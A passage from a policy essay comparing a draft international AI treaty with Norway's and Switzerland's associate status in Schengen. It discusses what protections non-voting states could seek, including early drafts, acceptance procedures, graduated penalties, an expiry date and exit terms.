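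The draft also lacks the court and the body of shared law that support Schengen. If Norway and another member disagreed about what the treaty required, the Executive Council would decide who had broken the rules, and it could also rewrite those rules. Scher and colleagues based much of their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages parties to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but they left that route out.

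The EU's court gives the associated states limited protection, since an unresolved difference over the meaning of a rule can end their association. They benefit mainly from the court's consistent interpretation of the rules, which makes their obligations more predictable. A limit of 10^24 FLOP needs much less interpretation than visa law. An independent panel would be most useful for the draft's ban on research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, which needs far more interpretation.

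### What a non-voting state could ask for

The United States and China are unlikely to give up their vetoes, but a non-voting party could ask for several protections that would leave those vetoes in place.

A standing right to speak is probably the easiest to grant, since it would take little more than the Council's time. A small state should ask for this right to cover any decision that creates duties for it, whichever body makes the decision. Wichmann argues that the way EU members cooperate with one another determines how far outsiders can take part. The associates had privileged access while states decided on each other's requests for legal help case by case. That access eroded when the EU began to require its members to recognise one another's court decisions. An AI treaty could change in a similar way, for example if locks built into chips replaced limits on training. A right to discuss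 training limits would then be of little use.

That right would be more useful if members saw drafts early, as Norwegian experts already do in Schengen. The AI treaty's technical body could send proposed limits and lists of approved techniques to every member 30 days before the Council considered them, or at the same time as the Council in an emergency. The main difficulty is secrecy, because explaining why a limit must fall might reveal a dangerous training method. The technical body could send the proposed limit to all members and the full reasons only to officials with security clearance.

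An acceptance step would be even more valuable, because it would give a state a chance to refuse, as Swiss voters had with the firearms directive. The Council would probably object that 100 members could make 100 demands for exceptions. One compromise is the rule in the main treaty on safety at sea, under which many technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the parties object. A similar rule wouldn't protect Norway if it objected alone, but it would stop two governments from imposing a lasting change that many members opposed. Urgent limits could still apply in the meantime.

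Penalties should be proportionate, so that a state that fails to register a cluster of 20 chips does not face the same consequences as one that hides a large data centre. If the Council found a violation, the draft would let it require closer monitoring, remove hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force, in any order. A non-voting party could ask for a fixed sequence that began with monitoring and suspended permission for new training before anyone removed chips. Members would impose mild penalties more readily than severe ones, so the party should also ask for a review by someone other than the Council.

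The draft provides for regular reviews, but the review conference could only assess the treaty, while the Council would keep the power to change it. An expiry date would be stronger. To prevent a gap in the ban, the limits could remain in force for another year while members negotiated an extension.

A route to a seat would be the hardest to obtain. In Slapin's model, a powerful state has reason to share a lasting veto if it expects to need one itself someday. The United States and China would already have vetoes. They might admit the Netherlands because they needed its machines, but they would have less reason to admit Norway. States with little leverage could ask for one voting seat that rotated among them. They could use it to block a decision only if the Council gave their representative a veto too, but the representative could at least attend every debate.

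The terms of exit deserve the most effort, because they affect how seriously the Council would take a state's other requests. A state could ask to keep its chips after leaving, provided inspectors stayed and the limits on training still applied. Switzerland could then leave without losing its Alps supercomputer. In the earlier example, the loss from leaving might fall from 100 points to 60, and the Council would have to consider Swiss objections but could keep the ban.

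Scher and colleagues could reply that Switzerland might expel the inspectors and exceed the training limit within about two weeks. Their draft contains two possible safeguards. The technical body could slow the connections between chips, and the Council could have a way to switch the chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls of the second kind to need another two to five years of development. Until then, Switzerland could realistically hope to keep its supercomputer only with slower connections and resident inspectors.
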